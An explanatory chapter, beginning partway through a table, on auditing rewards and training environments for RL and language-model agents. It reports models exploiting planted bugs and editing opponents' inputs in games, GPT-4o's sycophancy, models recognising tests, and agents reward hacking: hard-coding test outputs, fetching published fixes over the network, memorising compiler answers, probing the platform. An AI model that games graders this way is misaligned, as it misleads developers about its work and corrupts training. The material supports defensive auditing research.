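| Kimi K2.5 | 1.8 | 40 | 31.4 | 2.9 | 19.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.2 | 8 | 34.3 | 31.4 | 20.2 |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 12 | 50 | 28.6 | 0 | 22.7 |
| GPT-5-Codex | 23.6 | 40 | 26.5 | 2.9 | 23.3 |
| GLM-5.1 | 10 | 28 | 60 | 5.7 | 25.9 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 56.3 | 32 | 25.7 | 0 | 28.5 |

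The averages hide large differences. Gemini 3.1 Pro used the bugs least of all the models but edited its opponent's input far more than any other, so a model's use of one kind of shortcut is a poor guide to its use of another. Only five games had a planted bug, which gives about 25 sessions per model, so small gaps in the table mean little. The gap between 28 and 36 percent, for example, is two sessions.

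In separate experiments with five models, harder games generally led to more hacking. Explicitly forbidding hacking reduced it but didn't eliminate it. Raising the stakes had little effect, for example when the model was told it would be replaced if it lost. The Claude and Gemini models hacked slightly less when the stakes were higher. When models kept their memory over ten games of Wordle, those that had used the hidden answer once almost always used it again.

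The program can show that a model used a shortcut, but not why. In the runs reported in the table, the instructions told models to follow the rules of the game and didn't mention the other files, so a model might open one out of curiosity. A weak player might also put a large disk on a small one by mistake, and the program would record that as exploiting the bug. Roth and colleagues point to repeated use and to reasoning in which models acknowledge the rules before breaking them. The runs that explicitly forbade hacking are stronger evidence, because the instructions told the model what the tester expected.

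### A launch without the needed test

A fault that no test covers can reach users, as happened with GPT-4o. In April 2025, OpenAI updated the model, which was then ChatGPT's default. The updated model flattered users and endorsed their doubtful ideas, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days.

*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that training for the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thought this had weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. The update did well in standard evaluations and in a trial with a small number of users, though some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had no pre-launch evaluation that specifically tracked sycophancy, and it launched the update because of the positive results.

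The user trial was poorly suited to finding this fault, because flattery tends to win approval. A scenario test could have shown whether users liked the agent because it helped them or because it agreed with them. For example, a tester could submit the same business plan twice, once as the user's own and once as a stranger's, and ask for a score out of ten. The designer would expect authorship not to affect the score, and the pass rule might allow an average difference of half a point over 200 plans. The symmetry rule for the two lanes in Tug-of-War uses the same idea.

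### When the tests become the reward

If a designer can write good tests, the agent could learn from them directly. *Test-driven Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Control* (Yu, Wu and Ke, 2026) replaces the handwritten reward with two kinds of test on whole trajectories. Pass-fail tests define success, and indicative tests measure progress with a number, such as average speed. The designer doesn't have to decide how much weight to give each test.

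Their algorithm compares pairs of trajectories by going down a list until something separates them:

1. If both pass every pass-fail test, they tie.
2. Otherwise, the one that passes more of these tests is better.
3. If the numbers are equal, the one that passes the test that past trajectories have passed least often is better.
4. If they are still equal, the indicative tests decide, starting with the one on which past results leave the most room for improvement.

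A neural network learns a return that agrees with these comparisons. A second network divides that return into rewards for single steps, and an ordinary learning algorithm trains the agent on those rewards.

In one task, a simulated two-legged robot has to run at a speed of 8 while keeping its torso upright and above a height of 1.2. The standard handwritten reward combines scores from 0 to 1 for height, uprightness and speed:

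$$r = \frac{3 \cdot \text{height} + \text{upright}}{4} \cdot \frac{5 \cdot \text{speed} + 1}{6}$$

Suppose one robot crouches to run at full speed, scoring 0.8 for height and 1 for the rest. Another stands tall but runs more slowly, scoring 0.8 for speed and 1 for the rest. The formula gives the crouching robot 0.85 and the taller one 0.83. Under Yu and colleagues' rules, each robot fails one test, so their ranking depends on which of those two tests agents have passed less often. If agents have mastered speed but not height, the taller robot ranks higher, and training shifts towards height.

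In the experiment, the agent trained on the handwritten reward ran fast and upright but too low. The test-driven agent ran just as fast and met the height and uprightness requirements. Across the benchmark's tasks, the test-driven method matched or beat handwritten rewards with the learning algorithm SAC, but fell well short of them on some tasks with PPO.

The test-driven agent's movements were also less steady on all three measures, probably because the tests evaluated whole trajectories and none measured steadiness. Yu and colleagues suggest adding a test for variation in height. An agent trained on tests can get worse at anything the tests leave out, just as an agent trained on a reward can get worse at anything the reward leaves out.

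The Reward Design Agent, described in *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026), keeps a conventional reward but revises it based on observed behaviour. A language model that can interpret images divides an instruction into subtasks and writes several candidate rewards. The system trains an agent on each reward, and the model scores videos of the results subtask by subtask. The model then rewrites the best reward to correct the faults in the videos. This cycle runs five times.

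One instruction was to walk to a package, stand behind it, keep contact and push it to a target. An early agent moved the package by leaning its torso on it. This met the benchmark's criterion for full success, but its alignment with the instruction was only 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1. The model generated feedback that the hands were barely touching the package, then changed the code to reward pushing only while both hands were in contact. Over the remaining rounds, alignment rose to 0.68. Eureka, an earlier system that revises rewards using statistics instead of videos, reached 0.28 and produced robots that threw the package.

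| Tasks | System | Alignment with instruction | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 tabletop tasks | Reward Design Agent | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| 12 tabletop tasks | Eureka | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| 4 humanoid tasks | Reward Design Agent | 0.70 | 0.42 |
| 4 humanoid tasks | Eureka | 0.47 | 0.52 |

The better-aligned system completed fewer of the humanoid tasks, so a designer who ranked the two systems by success rate would have chosen the worse-aligned one, which throws packages.

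The alignment scores call for some caution because GPT-5 reviewed the videos during the search and GPT-4.1 gave the final scores. Both models come from OpenAI and may make similar mistakes about what a video shows. If they do, the final scores would miss the same errors as the search. Human ratings of a sample of the videos would show how far to trust the scores.

### Coverage, overfitting and recognition

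Knott and colleagues stress that a perfect score on their suite wouldn't mean an agent is robust, because no suite covers every situation. Ten yes-or-no details of a scene make 1,024 combinations, so ten tests cover about 1 percent of them. An automated adversary searching for failures in a cooperative game finds useless ones, such as when a partner stands at the serving counter and blocks every delivery. Knott and colleagues instead watched their trained agents, played alongside them in deliberately odd ways, and turned the failures they found into new tests.

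Using a test to improve an agent also changes what the test can measure. Once 2 percent of CoinRun's training levels have a coin in a random place, moving the coin no longer tests how the agent handles something absent from training. Designers can also overfit to tests the agent never trains on, by trying changes until the suite passes. Knott and colleagues developed their method on existing kitchen layouts, then built four new layouts, with new tests, for the evaluation. A designer with a single environment can set some situations aside and run them only once, just before release. These should differ in kind from the other tests, since a familiar test with the plates moved would reveal little.

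Language models add another difficulty because they can sometimes tell that they are being tested. Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, gave models transcripts from tests and from real use. If shown one of each, the best model would pick out the test about 83 percent of the time. If a model behaves better when it thinks it is being tested, its pass rate will overstate how well it behaves in real use. In the text games, a file of the opponent's private instructions might look like bait, and a model that left it alone for that reason would get the same score as one that respected the rules.

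To check whether an agent behaves differently when it recognises a test, a designer can run each scenario in two versions. One has obvious signs of a test, and the other is made to resemble ordinary work, with realistic file names and a plausible history. If the agent passes more often in the first version, the second gives the better estimate of its ordinary behaviour. If the pass rates match, the agent may still have recognised both versions as tests.

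## Auditing the environments that train language-model agents

Scenario tests examine an agent after training. When the agent is a language model, its developer can also examine the training environments, which are often thousands of programming tasks graded by a program. Many of these tasks come from open-source projects, along with the tests that grade them. The people who wrote those tests wanted to check one change to their own software, and had no reason to ask whether someone could pass the tests without doing the work.

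### How a coding task pays reward

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains the grading in SWE-bench, a widely used set of such tasks. Each task starts from an issue, a report of a problem that a project's maintainers have since fixed. The agent receives the issue and the repository (the project's code) as it stood before the fix. It writes a patch, a change to that code, and two sets of tests then run on the result. The first set fails on the old code and should pass once the issue is fixed. The second passes both before and after the maintainers' fix, and checks that the patch hasn't broken anything else. The agent doesn't see the tests, and it succeeds only if all of them pass. In training, success typically earns a reward of 1 and anything else earns 0.

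Suppose the delivery robot's software calculates the distance to the dock by subtracting the robot's square from the dock's. Someone files an issue because the distance is negative once the robot has passed the dock. The maintainers' repair, called the reference fix, removes the minus sign from negative results. Their new test puts the robot on square 8 and the dock on square 6, and passes if the software returns 2.

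A patch that returns 2 whenever the robot is on square 8 also passes, even though it gives the wrong distance for every other square beyond the dock. The grader can also reject correct work. If the maintainers put their repair in a helper function and the test calls that function by name, a patch that corrects the distance without creating the helper fails.

Both errors change what the agent learns. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on training two large language models, uses a common method in which the agent attempts each task 16 times. Before some later adjustments, the training signal for attempt *i* is its reward minus the group's average:

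$$A_i = R_i - \bar{R}$$

If 4 of the 16 attempts pass, each pass gets a signal of 1 − 0.25 = 0.75 and each failure gets −0.25. Training makes the passing attempts more likely and the failing ones less likely, so it reinforces a wrong attempt that passes as strongly as a correct one, and discourages a correct attempt that fails. A task that rejects every attempt does less harm, because all 16 signals are zero.

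### Tests that reject correct work

OpenAI audited two sets of tasks in 2026. Developers use both sets to measure models rather than train them, but they grade training tasks the same way and also build many of them from old repairs.

The first set, SWE-bench Verified, contains 500 tasks that OpenAI had selected in 2024 from 1,699 candidates, each reviewed by three engineers. In February 2026, OpenAI returned to 138 of them that its model o3 hadn't solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any fault they reported. They found serious faults in 59.4 percent of the 138:

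| Fault | Share of the 138 tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The tests require one particular implementation | 35.5% | The tests import a function by a name that the issue never mentions |
| The tests require behaviour that the issue doesn't describe | 18.8% | The original repair fixed three issues, but the task describes only one |
| Other faults | 5.1% | |

OpenAI audited tasks that a strong model had struggled with, so the 59.4 percent fault rate doesn't apply to the whole set. The 82 faulty tasks it found mean that at least 16 percent of the 500 are faulty. The true share could be higher, since the audit didn't cover the other 362.

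A model can still pass a task like this if it has seen the answer. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had classed as almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter with a specific name that the issue didn't ask for. In its reasoning, the model recalled the name from the project's release notes. OpenAI also got models from three companies to reproduce details of reference fixes from memory.

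OpenAI therefore recommended a newer set, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew that recommendation in July. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as possibly broken. The flagged tasks then went through two separate reviews. Investigator agents, with a researcher making the final decision, judged 200 tasks broken (27.4 percent of the set). Engineers working in groups of five judged 249 broken (34.1 percent). OpenAI estimates that about 30 percent of the set is broken. The other 445 tasks had no second review, so these counts leave out any broken tasks that the filter missed.

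The best score on SWE-bench Pro had by then reached 80.3 percent. If 30 percent of the tasks are broken, a model with that score must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some of those passes may be undeserved, because "broken" includes tasks whose tests check too little and let an incomplete fix through. The engineers chose weak tests as the main fault in 9.4 percent of the set, while the agents did so in only 4.1 percent. This fault is easy to overlook because a developer who investigates failures has little reason to investigate a pass.

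### Writing wrong patches on purpose

To find tests that accept wrong work, someone has to produce wrong work that passes. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, had language models do this for 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The study is a preprint with a single author, and the 49 tasks come from only two of the benchmark's twelve projects. Its method is more careful than its size suggests:

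1. An attacker model receives the issue, the tests that the fix has to pass, and the first 30 lines of the reference fix, labelled as the answer it must not give. It proposes up to three patches that should pass without solving the issue.
2. The tests run on every patch that the attacker is reasonably confident about.
3. A program compares each passing patch with the reference fix, ignoring spacing and comments, and discards copies.
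4. For the rest, another model writes a script that calls the changed code on 6 to 12 inputs and marks the inputs that the issue describes. The script runs twice on the reference fix, to remove inputs with unstable results, and once on each patch.
5. The task counts as hackable if any passing patch gives a different result from the reference fix on any input.

For the robot's software, the script might try squares 8, 9 and 10 with the dock on square 6. The reference fix returns 2, 3 and 4, while the patch written for square 8 returns 2, −3 and −4. The results differ on squares 9 and 10, which the maintainers' test left out.

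Rajan used two of Anthropic's models as attackers, first Claude Sonnet 4 and then the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5. The figures for Sonnet 5.5 are averages over three runs.

| Attacker | Tasks with a passing patch | Passing patch differs from the reference fix | Differs on a case the issue describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 | 28.6% | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 65.3% | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Sonnet 5.5, without the 30 lines | 49.0% | 32.0% | 10.2% |

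Some of the accepted patches checked whether a particular test was running, and others returned the test's expected value as a constant. But a patch that differs from the reference fix isn't always wrong, because many issues have several valid solutions. Rajan read the 18 differing patches from Sonnet 4 and considered some borderline. Counting only the clear cases lowers the rate from 22.4 to 16.3 percent. Nobody read the 179 differing patches from Sonnet 5.5, so the 57.8 percent is less certain than its precision implies.

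### Why the rate depends on the attacker

The tests were the same in all three rows of the table. The rate more than doubled because the second attacker was better at finding patches. Even Sonnet 5.5 missed at least six tasks in each run. Its three runs flagged 28, 29 and 28 tasks, and 35 different tasks in total. A low rate may therefore reflect either good tests or a weak attacker, and a published rate is hard to interpret without the attacker's name and results from several runs.

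The results also depend on what the attacker is shown. When Sonnet 5.5 could not see the 30 lines of the reference fix, it often produced the correct fix while trying to write a wrong one. This happened in 28 of its 91 passing patches, compared with 6 of 141 when it could see the lines. When a fix is only a line or two long, the shortest patch that passes may be the fix itself. The model may also have remembered some fixes from its training data, as OpenAI's audit found for other models.

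An audit that treated every passing patch as an exploit would count these correct fixes as evidence against the tests. Rajan's first version made this mistake and reported 28.6 percent for Sonnet 4. In three of the 14 tasks it counted as hackable, only the reference fix had passed the tests.

These attackers saw the tests and had instructions to cheat. A model in training normally sees neither the tests nor the reference fix, but it makes many attempts, and training reinforces whatever earns reward. The hackability rate measures what the tests would allow, which may differ greatly from what a particular model does.

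Pass rates can't replace the attack as a way to find hackable tasks. Rajan collected results from 134 systems that had attempted these tasks, and they passed the tasks Sonnet 5.5 could hack 28.6 percentage points more often than other tasks of similar difficulty. Most of that gap arose because a task has to be passable before anyone can hack it, not because systems were benefiting from weak tests. Flagging every task that Sonnet 5.5 had passed at all gave almost the same gap, 27.1 points. Pooling the three runs left some evidence that hackable tasks were easier to pass even among passable ones (p = 0.014).

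### Repairs that cause the opposite error

When an audit finds a wrong patch that passes, the natural repair is to add a test that the patch fails. Rajan had a model write such tests and ran them on the reference fix, which failed 65 (61.9 percent) of the 105 tests that gave a clear result. Six failing tests that a model judge had approved turned out, on closer inspection, to have ordinary bugs, such as importing from the wrong place or checking for the reverse of a function's documented behaviour. Adding a test like that would make the grader reject correct work too.

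Developers often ask another model to judge whether a new test does its job. Across four versions of the repair process, Rajan's judge approved 92 tests as blocking a wrong patch. Running the tests on both the reference fix and the wrong patch gave a clear answer for 61 of them:

| Reference fix | Wrong patch | Effect of adding the test | Number of tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes | Fails | Blocks the wrong patch | 31 |
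| Passes | Passes | None | 16 |
| Fails | Either | Rejects correct work | 14 |

The judge was right about half the time. Discarding tests that fail on the reference fix raised its accuracy to 26 out of 42, since this removed the last row but not the one above it. Without that filter, the judge reported that 7 of 8 hackable tasks were repaired, but execution confirmed only one of those repairs.

The judge's mistakes are factual. It reads the test and the patch and predicts what would happen if someone ran them together, which a computer can check directly. Execution only helps if the surrounding code works, though. Rajan found two faults in the repair pipeline that had raised no error. Three of the four versions had read the wrong patches from an overwritten file, so 19 of their 20 targets differed from the patches that had passed, which makes the results for those versions hard to interpret.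 The other fault was in a script for rechecking patches, which had applied the parts that fitted, dropped the rest and run the tests anyway. Before the execution checks, the preprint had claimed 9 repaired tasks out of 11.

### Wrong fixes in training data

The same comparison can show how often wrong work has already passed the tests. The SWE-smith team, which built a system for generating coding tasks, released 5,016 trajectories that it had used to train the model SWE-agent-LM-32B by imitation. Each trajectory was included because its patch had passed the tests. Rajan set aside patches whose text matched the reference fix, then checked 873 trajectories, one per task from 12 projects.

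| Result | Trajectories | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Differs from the reference fix on some input | 530 | 60.7% |
| Differs on a case the issue describes | 169 | 19.4% |
| Judged to be a wrong fix | 60 | 6.9% |

The first two rows come from running the code. The third requires judgement, because running the code can show that two patches behave differently but not which one is right. A model compared each of the 169 differences with the issue and classified 91 as harmless, for example because only the order or format of the output had changed. It left 18 undecided. In 15 of the harmless cases, the agent's patch followed the issue more closely than the reference fix did.

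The reviewing model could only dismiss differences that execution had found, so it couldn't invent faults, though it could still misjudge a real difference. A second model, which didn't see the first one's verdicts, agreed on 56 of the 60 wrong fixes and flagged 32 more. This puts the share of wrong fixes between 6.4 percent (flagged by both models) and 10.5 percent (flagged by either). No person checked the verdicts.

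Some of the wrong fixes had serious faults. One removed security checks from part of a login system, and another loaded only 400 of the 589 components it should have. The model was trained to imitate these trajectories as examples of good work. The same method found that 5.4 percent of the fixes were wrong in the training data for another coding model, R2EGym-32B, and 2.3 percent in a sample from Nvidia's Open-SWE-Traces.

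These percentages depend heavily on what an auditor accepts as proof. On DeepSWE, a newer benchmark, Rajan examined 1,344 passing patches from five leading models and confirmed 12 as wrong, or 0.9 percent. Confirmation required a difference on a stated requirement and agreement from three model reviews. According to Rajan, an audit called TestJack rejected 43.5 percent of passing attempts on the same benchmark. It rejected attempts that failed a newly written test that the reference solution passed. The two audits covered different models and attempts, but that can hardly explain an almost fiftyfold gap. Even if the reference solution passes a new test, the test may require something that wasn't in the task. A rule as strict as Rajan's, however, will miss many real faults.

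### Corrupting the reference answer

Some tasks ask for a result, such as a fitted curve or a table of measurements, and have no patch to compare. For these, Rajan reversed the procedure by starting from the correct answer and damaging it:

1. Take the output of the reference solution, which the grader should accept.
2. Make copies with known faults. Scale the numbers, add noise, shuffle the rows, delete part of the file, or replace values with blanks.
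3. Run the real grader on each copy. It should reject any copy that is worse than the precision the task allows.

Rajan applied this to 40 scientific tasks, using 780 damaged answers and no language model. Five of the graders accepted clearly wrong output. One checked only the number of rows in each table and the smallest value, so it gave full reward to tables in which every location was missing.

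A separate attack on these tasks had found none of the five faults. A coding agent had an hour per task to earn reward without solving the problem, and it scored zero on all 61 tasks it finished, including four of the five with faulty graders. An attacker looks for an easy way to a full score. A damaged copy of the right answer is hard to produce without the right answer, so attackers don't find it, but an honest agent with a bug in its last step might. Both checks use few enough resources to run together.

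### Screening before a training run

Developers who are about to train a model can run similar checks on their own environments. Xiaomi's team screened its coding tasks in several stages, according to *MiMo-V2.6*:

1. Run the tests before and after applying the reference fix, and repeat this eight times. Remove tasks whose results vary.
2. Have a coding agent attempt each task four times. A second agent reads the attempts, decides which are correct and compares its verdicts with the rewards. A disagreement in either direction sends the task for further review.
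3. Remove anything in the environment that reveals the solution, including leftovers from building and testing it, and restrict network access.
4. Have a "hack agent" search for ways to earn the reward without doing the task. Close whatever it finds and run it again.

Eight repetitions reliably catch only the more unstable tests. A test that fails at random 30 percent of the time has a 6 percent chance of passing eight times in a row, but one that fails 5 percent of the time has a 66 percent chance. Another developer's report, IQuest Research's *IQuest-Q1* (2026), describes a useful addition to the first stage, submitting a solution that does nothing and requiring it to fail.

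The hack agent started with examples of cheating from Xiaomi's earlier experiments. It also found many ways to cheat that the team had never seen in training and that its cleaning hadn't covered. After the team closed these, the agent found more in the next round, and the team continued until the agent found no successful exploit in any environment. Like Rajan's rates, this result covers only one attacker. A model in training keeps improving and may find an exploit that the hack agent couldn't.

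Xiaomi therefore kept auditing trajectories during training. For many of the coding tasks, a grading model compared all 16 attempts at a task, and when it confirmed that an attempt had relied on a leaked or outside answer, the software set that attempt's reward to zero before calculating the training signals. In the earlier example with four passes, suppose one was a confirmed hack:

| Treatment of the hack | Signal for the hack | Signal for each honest pass | Signal for each failure |
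|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the reward at 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| Set the reward to 0 | −0.19 | 0.81 | −0.19 |
| Exclude the attempt | None | 0.80 | −0.20 |

Giving zero reward to an attempt that uses a hack teaches the model to avoid the hack, while excluding the attempt from the training data only stops the model from learning the hack. IQuest Research excludes confirmed cases.

Confirmed hacking stayed below 2 percent of trajectories throughout Xiaomi's training of both models. Each training step used about 25,000 trajectories, so 2 percent would still be 500 per step. The figure counts only the cases the auditors caught, and Xiaomi doesn't report how many they missed. A developer could estimate this by adding known hacks to the trajectories under audit. If the auditors caught 80 percent of the planted hacks, a confirmed rate of 2 percent would suggest a true rate of about 2.5 percent,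 provided the real hacks were no harder to spot than the planted ones.

It is also unclear how much of the low rate came from screening, because Xiaomi had already trained the models on examples of MiMo noticing and correcting its own cheating, and there is no comparison run without those examples.

The grading model in this system can take reward away from a passing attempt but can't give it to a failing one, so the agent can't earn reward by persuading the grader that failed work is good. But nothing during training corrects a test that rejects good work, so the developer has to find such tests beforehand. Once the reference fix passes, only the second stage of Xiaomi's screening targets them.

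### Four kinds of check during training

Zarov and colleagues audited their environments before training Avalon-M1, but found many types of fault only when they read what the agents were doing. They ran a new audit every one to three days, each covering between 10,000 and 100,000 sessions. By the end they had merged 305 fixes across 114 environment repositories. Every audit used four kinds of check:

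| Check | What it looks for | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Rules for every session | Two final results, a result accepted after the end, or a reward that isn't a finite number | Errors in how the environment ends episodes or records reward |
| Health rates | Sessions that crash or disappear | Memory limits, stalled servers and other technical failures |
| Signatures | Suspicious patterns in the agent's commands or the environment's replies, such as text resembling the reference answer | Leaks and shortcuts of a known type |
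| Scores | Many sessions with exactly the same score, and the three best sessions in each environment | Constant answers, and high scores earned in an unintended way |

For the three best sessions, the researchers rebuilt the submitted work from the agent's recorded edits and examined what it did. They confirmed every finding in the raw logs before changing an environment.

Signatures can only detect exploits that someone has thought to search for. Reading the best sessions can reveal a new exploit, but only if it scores high enough to put a session in the top three. All four checks could miss an unfamiliar shortcut that earned a middling and variable score.

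The faults included many that had nothing to do with an agent seeking a shortcut. These were the larger categories, some of which overlap:

| Fault | Repositories with a fix |
|---|---|
| The environment revealed part of the reference answer | 60 |
| Technical failures ended sessions | 49 |
| The environment graded repeat submissions again | 48 |
| Wrong grading or unsolvable tasks | 34 |
| Input that had no grade ended the episode | 24 |
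| Several agents interfered with one another's files or grading | 24 |
| Checks blocked honest work, or results stayed hidden | 23 |
| Constant or trivial answers scored well | 16 |
| Existing software did work that the agent was supposed to do | 15 |
| The agent could recover the solution from elsewhere | 14 |

Leaked answers were the most common fault, and most came from feedback that someone had added to be helpful. One set of coding tasks, for example, responded to each failed submission by listing the hidden tests and which had failed. Other environments included the answer in an error message or in data attached to a result. Zarov and colleagues changed the feedback to report only whether the work was correct, the score and some counts.

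An environment can't remove answers that the model learned from its original training text. In a task about betting on cricket matches, the agents won 61.8 percent of their bets, while the market's odds implied 57.5 percent. The researchers say this is consistent with the model having memorised match results. In an insurance simulation, they slightly altered the historical storms so that agents couldn't recognise the year.

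### Why closing one route moves the behaviour

Several environments gave the agent access to later versions of a project's code, including the repair it was supposed to write. Zarov and colleagues removed these versions from one set of tasks, OpenSWE. In 24 of 66 sessions audited later, the agent had instead obtained the published code or repair over the network. Those sessions had an average reward of 0.58, compared with 0.05 for the other 42.

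The reward explains the change. Closing the first route didn't make honest work pay any better, so the next route still offered about twelve times as much reward as the alternative. The 24 sessions earned about 87 percent of all the reward in that sample, and training would have reinforced whatever they did. (The two groups may also have faced tasks of different difficulty, but that would have to be a very large difference to account for the gap.)

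The researchers couldn't disconnect every environment from the network, because some tasks need to download software. Instead, they wrote rules for each task that allow the network access it needs and block access to its published solution. The rules run outside the agent's workspace, so the agent can't edit them.

Something similar happened in a task where agents had to write a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run. The example programs were public, so an agent could store the correct output for each one instead of writing a real compiler. To prevent this, the environment already renamed parts of the programs and changed their spacing before grading. One agent's table of stored answers ignored names and spacing, so it matched all 518 altered programs and scored 1,247, compared with 289 for the best honest score. When the researchers made deeper changes to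 the programs, the table failed on 98.6 percent of them. A better table might still work, and the researchers regard using new programs for every grading as the only complete fix.

In both cases, the first repair blocked one method but left the underlying weakness in place. The compiler task needed programs that the agent had never seen, but the first repair only renamed things in familiar programs. For tasks that require software written from scratch, Zarov and colleagues stopped trying to catch borrowed programs while they ran. They now check what the submission contains when they build it, before it runs.

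These checks have to be somewhere the agent can't reach. Agents could change almost any file in their workspace, including the tools a grader might use there, so the researchers keep reference answers and make final decisions outside it. Agents in 25 environments probed the platform itself, but the researchers found no case in which an agent obtained credentials.

### False zeros and blocked honest work

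A technical failure can also teach the agent something false. If a session crashes and the environment reports a score of zero instead of an error, the learning algorithm treats the zero as a real result. Reporting an error lets the developer drop the session or run it again.

Such zeros affect some behaviours more than others. Suppose an agent would succeed 75 percent of the time if it tested its work thoroughly before submitting, and 50 percent of the time if it submitted immediately. Thorough testing uses a lot of memory, and half of those sessions crash and receive a zero. This lowers the measured success rate for thorough testing to 37.5 percent, so training favours submitting immediately. Dropping the crashed sessions makes thorough testing score higher again.

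*IQuest-Q1* therefore assigns each failure a cause before using it in training. A mistake by the agent counts as a normal result. If the environment failed for reasons unrelated to the agent's behaviour, the training software ignores the failure, and if the grader was at fault, the software discards the sample. Failures that the agent partly caused, like the memory crash, are more difficult. Ignoring every crash would let an agent avoid a bad score by crashing on purpose, so a developer also has to check whether crashes become more common as training continues.

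Measures against cheating can also wrongly give honest work a zero. Zarov and colleagues' checks sometimes blocked honest work, such as a legitimate build. The team now treats warnings raised while a program runs as information for the auditors, not as grounds for a zero, and repeats a check before letting it block anything. Blocks aren't permanent, because the environment reevaluates them each time the agent acts.

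## Making the checks a standard step in design

Zarov and colleagues found many of their faults only after training had begun and agents had earned reward from them. A designer who runs the checks in a fixed order can find the simpler faults before starting a long training run. The order also makes later failures easier to explain. If a robot falls down the stairs in a scenario test, the cause could be a bad reward, a flipped sign or too little training. A designer who has tested the reward and the wiring has fewer causes to investigate.

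### A working order

The stages run from checks that take minutes to checks that need a full training run.

| Stage | What to record | Result that stops the work |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Write the expectations | Each expectation as an observable event with a pass rule, and a ranking of a few trajectories | Two people disagree about whether a trajectory meets an expectation |
| 2. Inspect the reward | Returns of the ranked trajectories, indifference points, loops, scores of trivial policies, and the value that follows each ending | A reversed pair, too much accepted risk, or a loop or trivial policy that beats the task |
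| 3. Test the wiring | The reward that reaches the learner for known trajectories, and the values learned on probe tasks | A number that doesn't match the one worked out by hand |
| 4. Train briefly | Each part of the reward separately, predicted and realised returns, and some full rollouts | An average return above the best that the intended behaviour could earn |
| 5. Run scenarios | Passes and failures for each scenario, with the agent's version | A result that breaks the pass rule from stage 1 |
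| 6. Scale up | The same measurements after each increase in size or training | A scenario result that gets worse while the return rises |
| 7. Repeat | What changed, why, and which stages someone reran | A change that nobody has retested |

The stopping rule for brief training is easy to overlook because it applies when the result looks good. Suppose the corridor's designer adds the bonus of +1 for entering square 1 and assumes that the robot will collect it once. Under that assumption, the best possible return is 10.94. If the average return in the training log is 30, the robot is earning reward that the designer didn't know about, however many parcels it delivers.

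How far back the designer needs to go depends on what changed. After changing the reward, discount factor or step length, the designer returns to stage 2, because each of these can change how the trajectories rank. After changing the learning algorithm, the designer repeats the wiring tests. New training situations require new scenarios, because the old ones may no longer be unfamiliar to the agent.

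For a language-model agent, stage 2 means inspecting the grader. The simplest stopping rule is that the reference solution must pass and an empty one must fail. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) applied this rule to its repaired version of SWE-bench Pro, and all 642 tasks met it.

A stopping rule can also be too strict. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) twice set a hand check that had to succeed before an experiment could begin, and both checks failed. Zhang could have predicted the second failure from numbers already in the plan. Zhang then required every new rule to come with a calculation showing that sound work would pass at least 80 percent of the time.

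The corridor's scenario test would fail that requirement. The robot had to complete 3,000 runs without a fall to show that it falls in fewer than one episode in a thousand. A robot that falls once in 5,000 episodes is well within that limit but has only a 55 percent chance of passing. Allowing up to two falls in 6,300 runs gives the same 95 percent confidence, and that robot would pass 87 percent of the time. The designer has to choose between the two rules before seeing any results, because adding runs until the count looks acceptable would make the confidence figure meaningless.

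### Which changes a failed check justifies

When a check fails, the quickest repair is often to adjust the reward until the agent behaves. Knox and colleagues accept only two kinds of adjustment based on an agent's behaviour. A designer may tune shaping that is separate from the true reward, because shaping is part of the training method. A designer may also correct the true reward if the behaviour has revealed something about what the task's outcomes are worth. These are the two kinds of repair for the corridor robot:

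| What the designer sees | Justified change | Tuning to this agent |
|---|---|---|
| The robot drops parcels at the dock | Add the parcel's condition to the state and penalise breakage | Reward a slow approach until the dropping stops |
| The robot waits and never learns to deliver | Keep the true fall penalty, but train with a smaller one that rises to it | Lower the fall penalty permanently |
| The robot loops in and out of square 1 | Remove the bonus or replace it with potential-based shaping | Shrink the bonus until this robot stops looping |
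| The robot goes right when the dock is on the left | Vary the dock's position in training | Add a penalty for moving right |

Tuning might work for the robot being tested. But if the designer lowers the fall penalty back to 5, the reward again favours attempting a delivery with a 27 percent chance of success, and a later robot may attempt it. In the last row the reward was already correct, so changing it would add a fault.

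A designer can tell the two apart by writing down the reason for the change without mentioning the agent. "Broken parcels cost money" would hold for any robot, whereas "It delivers more often with a penalty of 5" describes one robot in one training run.

Knox and colleagues object to tuning the reward partly on principle, since a problem shouldn't change to suit a candidate solution. They also object that, in practice, a tuned reward gives an unfair advantage to the algorithm used for tuning. They suspect that designers usually train the final agent for longer than the agents they tuned with, so the reward is used with an agent nobody has tested it on.

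### Why one pass isn't enough

A reward can work with one agent and fail with a more capable one. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) wrote nine deliberately faulty rewards for four simulations: highway traffic, pandemic restrictions, insulin dosing and the Atari game Riverraid. They trained agents on these rewards and scored the agents with a true reward that they never received. Then they made the agents more capable, mainly by making their neural networks 100 to 10,000 times larger.

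The true reward fell in five of the nine cases. In four of those five it fell abruptly, because agents above a certain size behaved differently.

In one traffic task, the agent controlled a car joining a highway. The true aim was a short average journey, but the faulty reward measured average speed. Small networks let the car merge, which slowed the other cars slightly. Larger networks stopped it on the ramp. Some invented numbers show why this pays, with 20 cars on the highway, one on the ramp and 3 km to travel:

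| | The car merges | The car stops on the ramp |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the highway cars | 27 m/s | 30 m/s |
| Speed of the ramp car | 27 m/s | 0 |
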